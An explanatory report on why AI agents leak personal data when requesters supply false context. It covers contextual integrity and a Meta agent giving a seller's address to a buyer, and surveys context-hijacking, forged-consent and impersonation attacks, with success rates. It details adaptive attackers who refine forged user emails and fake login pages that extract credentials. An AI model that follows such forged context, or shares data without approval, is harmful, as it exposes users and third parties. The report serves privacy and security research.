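# Why AI agents' privacy judgments fail when the requester supplies the context

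## How an agent decides whether to share personal data

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and carries out tasks for a user, with access to the user's data and to tools such as email, a calendar or a web browser. Many of these tasks require the agent to exchange messages with an outside party. To book a restaurant table, sell a keyboard or arrange a medical appointment, it has to share some of the user's data and withhold the rest. This report uses "requester" for any outside party that asks the agent for data or action, whether a person, a company, a program or another agent.

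In late September 2026, Meta's agent Muse agreed to sell a computer keyboard for Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, and gave the buyer Robb's home address, as Grantham-Philips reported for the Associated Press in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026). The buyer turned up outside the house late at night, and Robb did not know about the deal. The buyer had asked for the address without using any deception. Robb had granted Muse "always allow" permissions on his Facebook Marketplace profile but assumed that it would check with him first. According to Grantham-Philips's updated report, the address was part of a template for replies to prospective buyers.

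### Contextual integrity

A flat ban on disclosing addresses would not have served Robb, because a buyer who has agreed to collect a keyboard needs to know where it is. Contextual integrity, a theory by Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, fits such cases. It defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, and the norms of the setting determine what is appropriate. She proposed it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, which existing theories of privacy had not explained satisfactorily. That article used two kinds of norm, which Zimmer (2005) sets out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*. Norms of appropriateness govern what sort of information people may reveal in a given setting (a patient tells a doctor about a physical condition but not about a salary), and norms of distribution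 govern how information may travel from one party to another. The fuller scheme that researchers now apply to AI agents comes from Nissenbaum's book *Privacy in Context* (2010).

In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), a later restatement of the theory, Nissenbaum denies that there is any presumption against sharing information. A tenant who gives a landlord details of his finances has not traded away privacy for an apartment, since landlords ordinarily expect to see them. An agent that refused every request would therefore be a poor model of privacy, because it would withhold information even when sharing was appropriate, such as when booking an appointment.

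Suppose Lena asks her agent to book physiotherapy at a clinic she names. The agent can read her medication list, insurance number and home address. While it is arranging the appointment, someone messages it to ask for the medication list.

Nissenbaum requires five values for a complete description of a flow. The sender is the agent, acting for Lena. The subject, the person the information describes, is also Lena. Agents often hold data about other people too. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech told Grantham-Philips that an agent with access to an inbox also reads what the user's friends and family wrote. The information type is a list of medications. The receiver is whoever wrote the message, but a name is not enough to describe them because Nissenbaum describes actors by the capacity in which they act. A physiotherapist who lives next door to Lena and writes out of curiosity about her health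 counts as a neighbour.

The fifth value is the transmission principle, the condition under which the information may be shared. Consent is the most familiar example, but Nissenbaum's book also lists confidentiality (which forbids the receiver to pass the information on), need, entitlement, compulsion, reciprocity, and sale. A norm may require consent from the subject or from a parent or guardian, and may treat it as necessary, sufficient, or both. Robb's trouble with Muse concerned the transmission principle. A buyer was a reasonable receiver and an address was reasonable to send for a pickup, but Robb believed that sharing it depended on his approving each deal, and the permissions he had granted contained no such condition.

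An agent needs all five parameters to judge a flow, partly because people often object to one that the law or the company has overlooked. When the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data that Facebook had gathered, people objected to the missing consent, but Nissenbaum notes that they were also angry about who had received the data. In two large survey experiments that she ran with Kirsten Martin, people's privacy expectations responded to all five parameters, and different people could interpret a description differently if it left one out. An agent therefore can't judge a flow just by knowing that "medical data is sensitive", because that covers only one of the five parameters.

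Once the agent has a description of the flow, it needs a norm to compare it with. In Lena's case, the norm might be roughly that patients' medication details go to the clinicians who treat them, in confidence, as far as the treatment requires. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, distinguish three results of the comparison. If the flow conforms to the norm, the analysis ends. If it breaches the norm, or no norm covers it, a second stage follows.

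### When a norm does not settle the matter

The second stage exists because the first is conservative. Any new practice departs from some established norm, so the first stage alone would rule out many beneficial changes along with the bad ones. Nissenbaum therefore treats a breach as only a prima facie violation. The evaluator then asks how the flow affects the interests of the people concerned and ethical and political values such as fairness and autonomy, and whether it supports the functions, purposes and values of the context. Nissenbaum gives established norms the benefit of the doubt throughout, because she presumes that they reflect a settled accommodation among many interests. She grants that critics may find this naive, and that some norms survive because they suit the powerful.

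Nissenbaum's 2010 book gives a medical example. Physicians must report certain diseases to public health officials, which departs from absolute patient confidentiality. Nissenbaum finds this acceptable because reporting, like confidentiality, serves the ends of health care, which include stopping the spread of disease. Her argument does not rely on other people's interests outweighing the patient's.

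The book's heuristic is a sensible way to review a new practice, such as a system that an institution wants to introduce, but it is less obviously suited to answering a message. People reviewing a practice can take months, consult those affected and look up the facts, while an agent has to do something similar within one exchange. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) applies both stages of the heuristic to agents and turns the second into questions such as whether an action serves the user's interests and whether it adequately protects third parties. Those are the right questions, but the facts that would justify an exception in the middle of a conversation will often be ones the requester has just asserted, and no public health authority has settled the exception beforehand.

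### Where purpose comes in

Purpose is not one of the five parameters, even though what the requester wants the list for plainly matters to Lena. It enters the theory elsewhere, through the aims of social contexts. Health care, for example, exists to cure disease and relieve pain, among other things. In the 2019 article, Nissenbaum describes such aims as the very essence of a context and regrets having given them too little emphasis before. They come up again in the last part of the second stage. Purpose also enters through need, one of the transmission principles, which ties a disclosure to something the receiver has to do.

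"Purpose" here could mean either the aim of the context, which for a clinic is to treat people, or what a particular receiver will do with the data. A physiotherapist at Lena's clinic might want the list of her medications to plan treatment safely, or to sell the details to a company that markets supplements. The context is health care in both cases, and the roles are the same. Anupam Datta, who worked with Nissenbaum on formal versions of the theory, has urged her to add a sixth parameter for use because American privacy rules for health and financial data refer to it so often. Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that she was increasingly persuaded.

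The transmission principle can include the purpose, which avoids adding a sixth parameter. For example, the medication list may go to a clinician only if the treatment requires it. But the purpose is still just as hard to observe. A role leaves evidence, such as a licence or an entry on a staff page, while an intention about future use may leave none, and the agent will usually have only the requester's statement of it.

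### From the theory to the agent

Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, turned this into a definition of what an agent ought to do. They represent the user's data as a vault U, a set of labelled items such as (dietary restrictions, peanut allergy). The user sets a task t. The requester sends a question q about some item u. The agent also has a privacy directive d, a short rule such as an instruction to share whatever can help with the task. The context c is the pair (q, t), and a correct agent behaves like this:

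- if u is in the vault and is appropriate to share under the directive d and the context (q, t), the agent returns u;
- otherwise it returns nothing.

The definition separates the agent's problem from the simpler one of keeping a secret, such as a password, which the agent should always withhold. A medication list is private when the agent is booking a restaurant but may not be when it is booking a doctor, so the same item can move between the two branches as q and t change. A developer also can't just write out a table of what may go to whom. Bagdasarian and colleagues point out that such a table covers only the data fields and contexts its author foresaw, and a real vault contains emails, texts and images.

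This formulation uses the directive in place of the norms of contextual integrity, because defining those norms remains an open problem. It also reduces the transmission principle to "per request", meaning that the requester asks and the agent decides. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's fuller version, the principle corresponds to the user's delegation, which covers what the user has authorised the agent to do, with what instructions and within what limits. They also extend the scheme from disclosures to actions in general, so that sending an email or changing a shared file counts as a flow from the party who requested it, through the agent, to whomever it affects.

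Delegation fits Lena's case better, but the scope of what she authorised is unclear. She said she wanted physiotherapy at a certain clinic. She did not mention medications, and few people would. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian observe that users grant autonomy in casual and ambiguous language, so the agent has to infer how far the authorisation extends. Lena's request can fairly be read as covering what her physiotherapist needs to treat her, but that is still an interpretation. Robb's experience shows that what a user thinks he has authorised can differ greatly from the permissions he actually gave.

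### What the requester can and cannot do

The requesters described so far have been honest. Testing an agent's judgment against a dishonest one requires a threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker knows and can do. Bagdasarian and colleagues assume the attacker knows how the agent works, including the kind of language model it uses, its initial instructions, the privacy directive and the user's task. The only part of the agent the attacker can't see is the model's internal weights. The attacker also knows the labels of the items in the vault but not their values, so they might know that it contains a medication list but not what is on the list.

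The requester can only send text and read the reply, and cannot alter the model, its instructions, the directive or the task. Someone who has broken into Lena's account and rewritten her request is a different sort of attacker. But the requester can write anything in the text. It may be an ordinary question that asks for more than the task requires, as when a restaurant asks about the user's relationship status, or it may be an attempt at context hijacking, which supplies a false context to make a wrong disclosure appear appropriate.

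The attack succeeds if the requester obtains an item that is private in the real context. A refusal or a made-up answer counts as successful protection. This is a reasonable way to score privacy, but an agent that shared nothing would score perfectly, so the score means little without a measure of how often the agent shares what it should. Bagdasarian and colleagues also limit the requester to one question and one answer, which they consider the hardest setting for an attacker, though a clinic's booking desk would normally get several turns.

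### Lena's medication list

If Lena's request covers whatever her treating clinician needs, the agent should send the list when the message comes from a clinician who is treating her and needs it, for instance because the planned treatment would be risky for someone on blood thinners. Otherwise it should not send the list. The table shows how the answer depends on the facts.

| | The agent should share the list | The agent should withhold the list |
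|---|---|---|
| Receiver | The physiotherapist who will treat Lena | A stranger, an advertiser, or a clinic employee with no part in her treatment |
| Purpose | The treatment requires knowledge of her medications | The requester wants the list for marketing, or out of curiosity |
| Transmission principle | Lena's delegation covers the disclosure, and the clinician will keep it in confidence | Lena has ruled the disclosure out, or the receiver intends to pass the list on |

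A requester qualifies for Lena's medication list only if the left-hand column applies in every row. A real physiotherapist who has no use for the list does not qualify, and neither does a company that has an urgent use for it but no part in her care. The other items in Lena's vault have their own conditions. The clinic's billing office may well need her insurance number, but that does not entitle it to her medication list.

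The agent can establish some of this without the requester's help. It knows from Lena's instruction that she wants physiotherapy and at which clinic, and it can see from her files what the list contains. But if the requester claims in the message to be the treating physiotherapist and to need the list before the first session, the right answer depends on two unchecked claims, statements for which the agent has only the requester's word.

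## The requester writes much of the context

Lena's agent has her request and her files, but it has to rely on a stranger's message for who wants the medication list and why. Other agents are in much the same position. Each of Nissenbaum's five parameters reaches an agent as text. The table lists the usual source of each value, who can write that source, and what a requester would gain from a false value.

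| Parameter | Where the agent learns it | Who can write that source | What a false value would achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The user's instruction, which makes the agent her representative | The user, but a requester can word a message as though the user had sent it | The agent carries out the requester's demand as the user's own |
| Subject | The user's files, and sometimes the request itself | The user, anyone whose emails or documents are in the files, and the requester | Someone else's record goes out as the requester's own |
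| Information type | The files, and the name that the request gives to the item | The same people | A sensitive item passes for a routine one |
| Receiver | The user's task, which may name an organisation, and the message, which names a person and a role | The user for the organisation, the requester for the person and role | A stranger receives what only a clinician should |
| Transmission principle | The user's delegation, and whatever the message says about consent, need or confidentiality | The user for the delegation, the requester for the rest | A forbidden disclosure looks authorised or necessary |

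Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that many seemingly unrelated attacks on agents use the same method. The attacker supplies a false value for a parameter, chosen so that the action would be appropriate if the value were true.

How much an agent can rely on a value depends on who could have written it. An agent may find a requester's role in an email signature, a quoted thread or what looks like a printout from a clinic's booking system, but a stranger can type any of these. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, distinguish three senses of a message's provenance. Claimed provenance is the origin stated in the text. Role-based provenance is the message's position in the conversation format, such as the place reserved for tool output. Authenticated provenance rests on something outside the text, such as a cryptographic tag that the writer has no key to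 produce.

Kawada and Kellis prove that if an agent's trust depends only on the transcript it reads, and either of two sources could have produced that transcript, then anyone who can write it gets the trust the agent gives to the more credible source. A message's position in the transcript gives little help with email, since an agent usually reads honest and dishonest messages through the same tool. Kawada and Kellis ran their experiments on reasoning problems in areas such as arithmetic and genetics, so they did not measure privacy failures. Their argument still applies to privacy because it does not depend on what the message is about.

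### The blanks in Lena's request

A requester who can only send messages can do little to change Lena's instruction or her files. But the way people delegate often leaves the receiver and the transmission principle for the requester to fill in. Lena named a clinic but not the person who will treat her, so the requester names that person. If her delegation covers whatever her treating clinician needs, she set the rule, but the requester says who the clinician is and what they need. The requester also supplies the promise to keep the list in confidence. A stranger who wants the list therefore has no reason to dispute Lena's rule, because claiming to satisfy it is enough.

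The stranger doesn't have to invent much, either. Someone who wanted medical details during a restaurant booking would have to bring up health care first, whereas Lena's agent is already dealing with a clinic, where questions about her health are normal. *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tested requests that stay close to the task like this. AI assistants planned a trip, a house purchase or an insurance package with an outside service agent, which asked for private details and gave a reason that fitted the task. For example, a property service might ask about a client's retirement plans, saying they would help in choosing a house. The service really was offering houses, and only its stated need for the information was a pretext. Across seven models, including GPT-5, the privacy attacks succeeded in 37% to 88% of cases.

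### Context hijacking

Bagdasarian and colleagues give a formal definition of this kind of attack. Write A for the agent, and suppose that item u is in the user's vault U but is private in the context c, the pair of the requester's question q and the user's task t. Then context hijacking is the difference between these two lines:

- A(q, t, U) = ∅, meaning that the agent returns nothing;
- A(q\*, t, U) = u, meaning that the agent returns the item.

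The attacker has replaced q with q\*, a question worded to make the agent believe it is in a more permissive context, c\*. The task, directive and data are the same in both lines.

If a context consists of a task and a question, a new question turns c into a new context, c\*, by definition. Releasing the item is still a leak, because the facts have not changed. The requester is the same party and wants the item for the same reason, and only the description is different. Bagdasarian and colleagues therefore judge the agent's answer to q\* by what was appropriate in the original context. The agent does not have the original context to compare against. It sees only c\* and has to work out from the text whether c\* is real.

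Their ordinary agent handles each question in two steps, and the false description can influence the first. In that step, the language model reads the task, the directive and the requester's question, decides whether an answer would be appropriate, and writes down its reasons. In the second, the model receives the user's data along with those reasons and is instructed to follow them strictly. Because the model reads the requester's text while forming its judgment, an invented circumstance can become one of the reasons. The model will then release the data in the second step because it follows those reasons as instructed.

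An attacker can also use contextual integrity in reverse, starting from the information they want and looking for a context in which sharing it would be appropriate. They can test possible contexts against the same norms the agent should apply, then word the question to suggest the one that fits best. For a medication list, a suitable context is easy to find, because the patient's own clinician is an obvious person to share it with.

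### Why a medication list is harder to guard than a password

An agent guarding a fixed secret can ignore every reason for revealing it. If it should always refuse, it does not need to understand the question, and an attacker has to make it break its rule. Much of the research on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) deals with rules of this kind, such as a ban on explaining how to build a bomb.

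Such a rule would not suit Lena's medication list or most other personal data. In the test data of Bagdasarian and colleagues, 20 of the 26 kinds of information were appropriate to share in at least one of eight everyday tasks. An attacker who wants one of these only has to claim a situation in which the agent's own rules call for sharing it. The researchers compare the attack to phishing, in which a fraudster invents an unusual situation to persuade a person to hand over a bank account number or password.

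An agent that logs in to websites for its user also can't follow a rule of never disclosing passwords. In *SEA*, a test of agents against confidence tricks, He, Han and colleagues (2026) observed agents that followed an attacker's directions to a fake login page, fetched the user's real credentials from the password manager and submitted them. An agent with access to a password manager is supposed to enter passwords on login pages, so the attacker only had to deceive it about which page it was on.

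Agents do much better when the limits on sharing are settled beforehand. In *POLAR-Bench*, Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a task and a written privacy policy from the user, then had another model probe it for protected details. The frontier models withheld over 99% of these details, but the weakest of the smaller models leaked more than half. Some requesters posed as clinicians or auditors, and some policies were conditional, such as allowing medication details only to a clinician. However, the test fixes in advance which details the agent must protect in each conversation, and nothing the requester says can make it correct to release them, so an agent that disbelieved every claim would lose no points for privacy. Llama 3.3 70B also wrote all the attack prompts, and a stronger attacker might have extracted more. Even so, good models seem able to keep to a limit the user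 has stated. The harder problem seems to be deciding whether a condition holds when the evidence comes from the requester.

So an agent can reason correctly and still leak data. Suppose someone messages Lena's agent, claiming to be her treating physiotherapist and to need the list. The agent believes the message, applies her rule, and concludes that it may send the list. If the message came from a company that sells supplements, Lena's data has leaked even though the rule was right and the conclusion followed from what the agent believed. A reviewer who checked only whether the agent understood medical privacy would find nothing to correct.

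Bagdasarian and colleagues say that even perfectly aligned agents may share data in a hijacked context. This is too generous to some real agents, because good judgment includes knowing what to believe. The researchers found models that took outlandish stories at face value, and better judgment would keep an agent from believing a stranger's claim of an alien invasion. The physiotherapy message is different because nothing about it is odd, and a real clinician might have written the same words.

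### The 2024 experiment

Bagdasarian and colleagues measured how often such attacks worked on Gemini Ultra, Gemini Pro, GPT-4 and Mistral Large, all long since replaced by newer models. They were testing a defence, AirGapAgent, which restricts the data available to the agent before the requester speaks. They compared it with the ordinary two-step agent described above, whose results are reported here.

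Gemini Ultra generated profiles of 20 fictional American users, each with 26 fields of basic, health and lifestyle information, from phone number to favourite food. The researchers wrote eight tasks, including answering a doctor's office before an appointment, booking a restaurant table, talking to a recruiter about a job interview and getting film recommendations. They paired every field with every task, giving 208 combinations per user and 4,160 test cases in all.

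In the plain version of a case, the requester asked the agent to share the field. In the hijacked version, a Gemini model added a short justification to that single question and could invent circumstances or consent. The agent then chose among the true value, two false values and a refusal.

The researchers computed two scores. Utility is the percentage of appropriate questions that the agent answered correctly. Protection, which they call privacy, is the percentage of inappropriate questions on which the agent did not give the true value. The table gives both scores for an easier subset of 2,400 cases, covering 20 fields and six tasks, in which it was clearer what the agent should share.

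| Model | Utility, plain question | Utility, hijacked question | Protection, plain question | Protection, hijacked question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 98.9% | 98.2% | 94.4% | 45.2% |
| Gemini Pro | 74.1% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4 | 79.6% | 100.0% | 93.8% | 31.4% |
| Mistral Large | 87.1% | 96.4% | 88.9% | 34.8% |

All four agents protected most of what they should have when asked plain questions, but a single invented justification brought all four below 50%. Protection also fell on the full set of cases, not just the easier subset, with Gemini Ultra's dropping from 88.5% to 33.1%. The drop was about as large when the agent answered the full set in its own words instead of in multiple-choice format.

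The utility scores indicate that the extra text made the agents much more willing to share, while leaving them able to find the right item and report it accurately. If the text had merely confused them, they should have done worse on the appropriate questions too, since those also carried invented justifications. Three of the four did better, and Gemini Ultra, which had almost no room to improve, stayed about the same. GPT-4 failed about a fifth of the appropriate questions in their plain form but answered all of them correctly once a justification was attached. A company that monitored only how often its agent gave requesters what they legitimately needed would have seen the attack as an improvement.

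The agents still distinguished to some extent between appropriate and inappropriate questions. Under attack, Gemini Ultra answered 98% of the appropriate questions and revealed the true value on 55% of the inappropriate ones, compared with 99% and 6% without the attack. The scores do not show why the agents shared more. They may have believed the invented circumstances and applied a reasonable norm to them, or the added text may have made them more compliant regardless of its content. Testing equally insistent text with no false facts would have helped to separate these explanations, but Bagdasarian and colleagues compared only plain and hijacked questions.

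The labels that decide what counts as appropriate also came from a model, Gemini Ultra, which was instructed to share what the goal required. The researchers then inspected the labels by hand. When they repeated the procedure 25 times, only one of the 208 labels changed, and other models largely agreed with the results. Consistent labels can still be wrong, though. One allows a recruiter to learn an applicant's vacation preferences, with the justification that employers need certainty when scheduling shifts. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) objects to model-written labels in general because they grade agents against the labelling model's judgments, which may not reflect what people would want.

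This objection affects the absolute scores more than the drop from plain to hijacked questions. Gemini Ultra probably benefited from being marked against its own labels, which may partly explain its high score on plain questions. But the plain and hijacked versions of a case share the same label, so mistaken labels alone could hardly produce a drop of 50 or 60 points between them. GPT-4, which wasn't used to make the labels, dropped further than Gemini Ultra did.

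Six fields were labelled inappropriate in every task: ethnicity, home address, social security number, driver's licence number, religious beliefs and sexual orientation. An agent could have protected these perfectly with a flat ban, so within this test they are fixed secrets after all. That reflects the choice of tasks more than the fields themselves. None of the eight tasks involves a delivery, and *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) gives a postal address as an example of information that is appropriate when arranging a delivery but not when requesting product support. Matt Robb's buyer needed an address too. With a wider range of tasks, fewer fields would have had the same label throughout, and a flat ban would have blocked more disclosures that the user needed.

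Tests on 2026 models still found the weakness, and it affected actions as well as disclosures. In tests by He and colleagues, attackers obtained money or credentials in 16.9% of Chinese-language tasks against GPT-6 and 84.3% against the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian got an email assistant to send unauthorised replies in nearly every scenario they tried.

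## Forged consent and approval

Lena's consent is the easiest thing a stranger could invent to get her medication list. She could have given it at any time, by phone, on a form or at the front desk, so her agent has no particular reason to expect a record of it. Where a norm treats consent as sufficient, a requester who seems to have hers also doesn't need to show that her treatment requires the list.

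Suppose someone claiming to be the clinic's intake coordinator asks Lena's agent for the list. The weakest support he can offer is his own word that Lena agreed. The agent can easily recognise this as a stranger's claim about her.

He has a better chance if he cites a policy or an earlier agreement, such as registration terms under which patients let their assistants send medication details before a first visit. Clinics may well have such terms, Lena could have accepted them without reading them, and her agent may never have seen them. Even a genuine agreement may no longer apply. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) describes how a permission that a user really gave can outlast the circumstances that justified it, and reproduces the problem on three agent systems. If Lena once emailed the clinic permission to have her medication list before a knee operation, an authentic copy of that email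 doesn't settle whether the clinic may have her current list for physiotherapy.

His best option is to write text that looks like Lena's own, so that the request no longer seems to depend on his word. He can sign a message with her name, or paste below his request a fake earlier email in which she tells the clinic that her agent will send the details. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian included a similar ranking in their instructions to a model that attacked an email assistant. It put the user's quoted words first, then a sender's paraphrase of them, then a sender's unsupported claim about what the user wants.

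### An automated search for attacks and defences

*Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (Zhang and Yang, 2025) describes an automated search for ways to extract private data. The search found claimed consent first and impersonated consent second. It used simulations in which one agent acts for the data subject, one for a sender who legitimately holds the subject's information, and one for a recipient who should not get it. In one scenario, the sender is a lawyer, the subject is a client accused of embezzlement, and the recipient is the lawyer's pen pal. Unlike Lena's agent, which has to judge whether its own user consented, the lawyer's agent has to judge whether the client did. A requester can invent either kind of consent in the same way.

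The agents wrote to each other through mock versions of Gmail, Facebook, Messenger and Notion. The subject's agent passed the information to the sender and then took no further part. It therefore never consented, and every disclosure to the recipient counted as a leak.

Zhang and Yang scored the leaks by "leak velocity", which is higher the more the sender discloses and the sooner it does so. A run scores 1 if the sender reveals every sensitive item in its first action and 0 if it reveals nothing. The percentages below are average scores over many runs, not the share of runs with any leak. In the initial tests, that share was typically 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the leak velocity.

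Giving the attacker a stronger model made little difference. With GPT-4.1-mini in all three roles under simple instructions, leak velocity averaged 31.2% over 100 scenarios. Giving the larger GPT-4.1 to the recipient, which was the attacker, raised the average only to 33.0%, while giving it to the sender cut the average to 16.5%. Zhang and Yang therefore kept GPT-4.1-mini in all three roles and searched for better instructions.

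The search alternated between attack and defence. In an attack phase, Gemini 2.5 Pro read transcripts of earlier attempts and rewrote the recipient's instructions separately for each of five scenarios. It developed 30 versions in parallel over ten rounds. Whenever one version outperformed all earlier ones, the search shared the most successful transcripts with all 30 threads. In a defence phase, the same model studied the worst leaks and rewrote a single set of sender instructions that had to work in all five scenarios. The next attack phase targeted the improved defence.

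| Attack | Defence | Leak velocity, five search scenarios | Leak velocity, 100 new scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | General privacy instruction | 3.4% | 31.2% |
| Claimed consent and urgency | General privacy instruction | 76.0% | 49.4% |
| Claimed consent and urgency | Consent rule | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| Impersonated consent | Consent rule | 42.2% | 17.6% (32.4% with guidance) |
| Impersonated consent | Identity-checking procedure | 7.1% | 2.9% (4.9% with guidance) |

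The consent rule required the sender to get explicit confirmation from the subject before sharing anything, so a recipient could no longer succeed just by claiming that the subject had agreed. In the next attack, the recipient forged that confirmation by writing a message in the subject's name, then cited it in a second message under its own name. Both messages came from the recipient's own account, and Zhang and Yang remark that such a forgery would never fool a human. The final defence is a fixed procedure in which the sender checks who wrote each message, asks the subject directly, and shares nothing until a reply arrives from the subject's own account.

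The table's attack names simplify what the search found. Of the five second-round attack instructions that Zhang and Yang list from one search, three forge consent. In the other two, the recipient poses as a rival journalist or reports that the subject is in hospital. The 42.2% averages results from the best attack for each scenario, so it doesn't isolate the effect of impersonated consent. A second search from the same starting point also produced mainly impersonation attacks, so the first is less likely to have found the tactic by luck.

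The jump from 3.4% to 76.0% is also partly due to the choice of scenarios. Zhang and Yang picked five in which direct requests leaked very little, and sampled the 100 new ones at random from an existing collection of privacy norms. They reused the defences unchanged in the new scenarios, but had Gemini 2.5 Pro adapt the attacks from worked examples. The gains were smaller than in the original five, though each attack still leaked more than the one before it and each defence brought leakage back down. When the model also received the most successful adaptations as guidance, impersonation's score against the consent rule rose from 17.6% to 32.4%, so the lower figure partly reflects a weak adaptation of the attack.

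### How far the identity check holds

Zhang and Yang searched for a third attack against the identity-checking procedure but found none that raised leakage further. They also had a language model write comprehensive privacy instructions without any search, and these did much worse against attacks, even though they included a requirement to verify identity and need. The instructions held leakage from direct requests to 1.4%, but a search for attacks against them raised it to 46.3%.

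*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) retested the procedure with a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Another round of automated search produced an attack that extracted 3.0% of the sensitive items, slightly more than the 1.9% extracted by the earlier impersonation. Three attacks that the researchers designed themselves extracted between 43.8% and 75.6%, and none of them needed forged consent. In one, the attacker asked the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, and the agent wrote down a person's health details as a contribution to joint work. The procedure starts when the agent receives a request for information, and the agent had not recognised this as one. The identity check therefore defended well against false claims of consent, but it had no effect when the agent did not consider whether it needed consent.

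The results also depend heavily on the model following the instructions. On DeepSeek-V3.2, impersonation extracted only 3.4% of the items even against the plain consent rule. In Zhang and Yang's tests, GPT-4.1 had a leak velocity of 6.8% in the same situation and 0% with the identity check. The small GPT-4.1-nano still had a leak velocity of 16.1% with the check.

Zhang and Yang's simulations included no real consent, so these figures don't show whether an agent would honour it. In ordinary conversation, the share of helpful actions fell from 93.4% under the general instruction to 31.2% under the identity check. Adding one sentence that told the agent to deal promptly with messages unrelated to sensitive information raised it to 96.2%. Shim and colleagues did test real consent, using legitimate requests to which the subject agreed when asked. Agents using the identity check shared 66.6% of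 the items they should have shared, so a clinic that really had Lena's permission might still fail to get her list.

Zhang and Yang also tried the impersonation outside their simulation, on GPT-5.1 running in OpenAI's Atlas browser with a live Outlook account. The attacker wanted another person's mental-health diagnosis. The attack succeeded in three of five trials, when the agent treated clearly spoofed messages as verified consent. In the other two, the agent flagged the consent as suspicious. Five trials are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the failure can also occur with a real application and a larger model.

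### From "the sender says she agreed" to "she agreed"

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's adaptive test, published in May 2026, used more convincing forgeries than a message from the wrong account. In an adaptive test, the attacker can revise its approach in response to what the target does. The target was an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its user had asked it only to read or summarise messages, and the attack succeeded if an incoming email got the assistant to send a reply.

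The researchers sampled 150 scenarios. A second copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the attack emails, running three independent streams per scenario with up to 15 rounds in each. After every failure, a judge model classified whether the assistant had attributed the claimed authorisation to the user or to the sender, and the attacker used that result to rewrite its email. The starting emails, in which senders typically asserted that the assistant had approval, succeeded in one scenario (0.67%). The adaptive attack succeeded in 145 (96.7%).

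The attacker's first email already worked in 61.4% of cases, so most of the increase came before the attacker had learned anything from the assistant's replies, not from persistence over as many as 45 emails per scenario. The main difference was probably the kind of evidence in the email. The attacker was instructed to prefer forged messages from the user over claims about the user, and a forged earlier message was its most common successful tactic. It also had the advantage of being able to read the assistant's instructions, and the assistant was instructed to send without asking first whenever it judged a reply appropriate. An assistant that had to check with its user before every reply would presumably have sent fewer replies.

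The emails that worked best against Claude Sonnet 4.6 also worked on other models without further tailoring. They succeeded most often against Gemini 3 Pro (92.6% of cases), followed by GPT-5.2 (89.3%) and GPT-5.4 (63.3%). This suggests the attacker had found more than a quirk in one model.

In one scenario that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian report in detail, a user asked her assistant to summarize messages about staff training. In the original email, the sender wrote that a colleague had cleared the assistant to confirm attendance. The assistant told the user she had given it no such instruction, and did not reply to the sender. The attacker then added what looked like an earlier email from the user about letting her assistant handle routine acknowledgements. This time, the assistant told the user what she had "mentioned" in that email and offered to send the confirmation.

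The next version used vaguer wording, and the assistant declined because a formal compliance record seemed to go beyond what the user had approved. After the attacker rewrote the forged email to cover exactly this type of confirmation and added that other departments had already replied, the assistant sent the confirmation.

At first the assistant treated the user's consent as the sender's claim, but after seeing the forged email it treated that consent as fact. It still reasoned carefully, and its refusal in the middle round was a sensible reading of a limited permission. But it now considered only what the permission covered, not whether the user had given it. Its objections also helped the attacker, because each one showed what the next forgery had to include.

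Access-control logic, a notation that security researchers use for reasoning about who may authorise what, makes the missing step explicit. Write R for the requester, L for Lena and p for the statement that her agent may send the list. The agent moves from the first of these lines to the second:

- R says (L says p);
- L says p.

The requester's statement that Lena consented establishes her consent only if he has the right to speak for her, and she has given the clinic no such right. An agent that treated the consent as something the requester had claimed could still decide to believe him, but it would know that it was relying on his word.

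The replies in this test were mostly routine acknowledgements, and the assistants were not disclosing private data. The middle round suggests that an assistant becomes more careful as the consequences grow, so it might hesitate longer over a medication list than over a training record. But the live trial by Zhang and Yang involved a medical diagnosis, and a much cruder forgery succeeded in three of five attempts.

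### Misattribution

An agent misattributes text when it treats the requester's words as the user's, or as a trusted record, even though the available evidence shows where they came from. The impersonation in Zhang and Yang's simulations is a clear example. The consent message came from the recipient's account, which the agent could see. To avoid the mistake, the agent needed only to compare the name in the message with its sender.

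More reasoning did not reliably help models resist forged consent. Zhang and Yang found that models facing an impersonation typically stated at the start of their reasoning that they had consent, then built on that false premise. Longer reasoning can therefore leave the premise unexamined. With gpt-oss-20B as the sender's model, raising the reasoning effort from low to medium produced about seven times as much text against the consent rule, but leak velocity rose from 11.7% to 27.2%.

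*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers an explanation for such errors. The researchers examined the internal states of four open models and found that the models identify who is speaking largely by how the text sounds, even when the text is labelled with a different source. Text written like a user's still registered mostly as user text after the researchers labelled it as tool output. They also ran attacks on commercial models, including GPT-5, but did not examine those models' internal states. If larger commercial models work the same way, a forged email in Lena's style has an advantage over a plain claim about her.

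Software can also make the mistake before the model has read anything. When a long session nears the limit of what a model can take in, many agent programs have a model summarise the earlier part and continue from the summary, a step called compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. In every one, the program inserted the summary as a user message. The summary may contain sentences from emails, web pages and strangers, which are then labelled as coming from the user.

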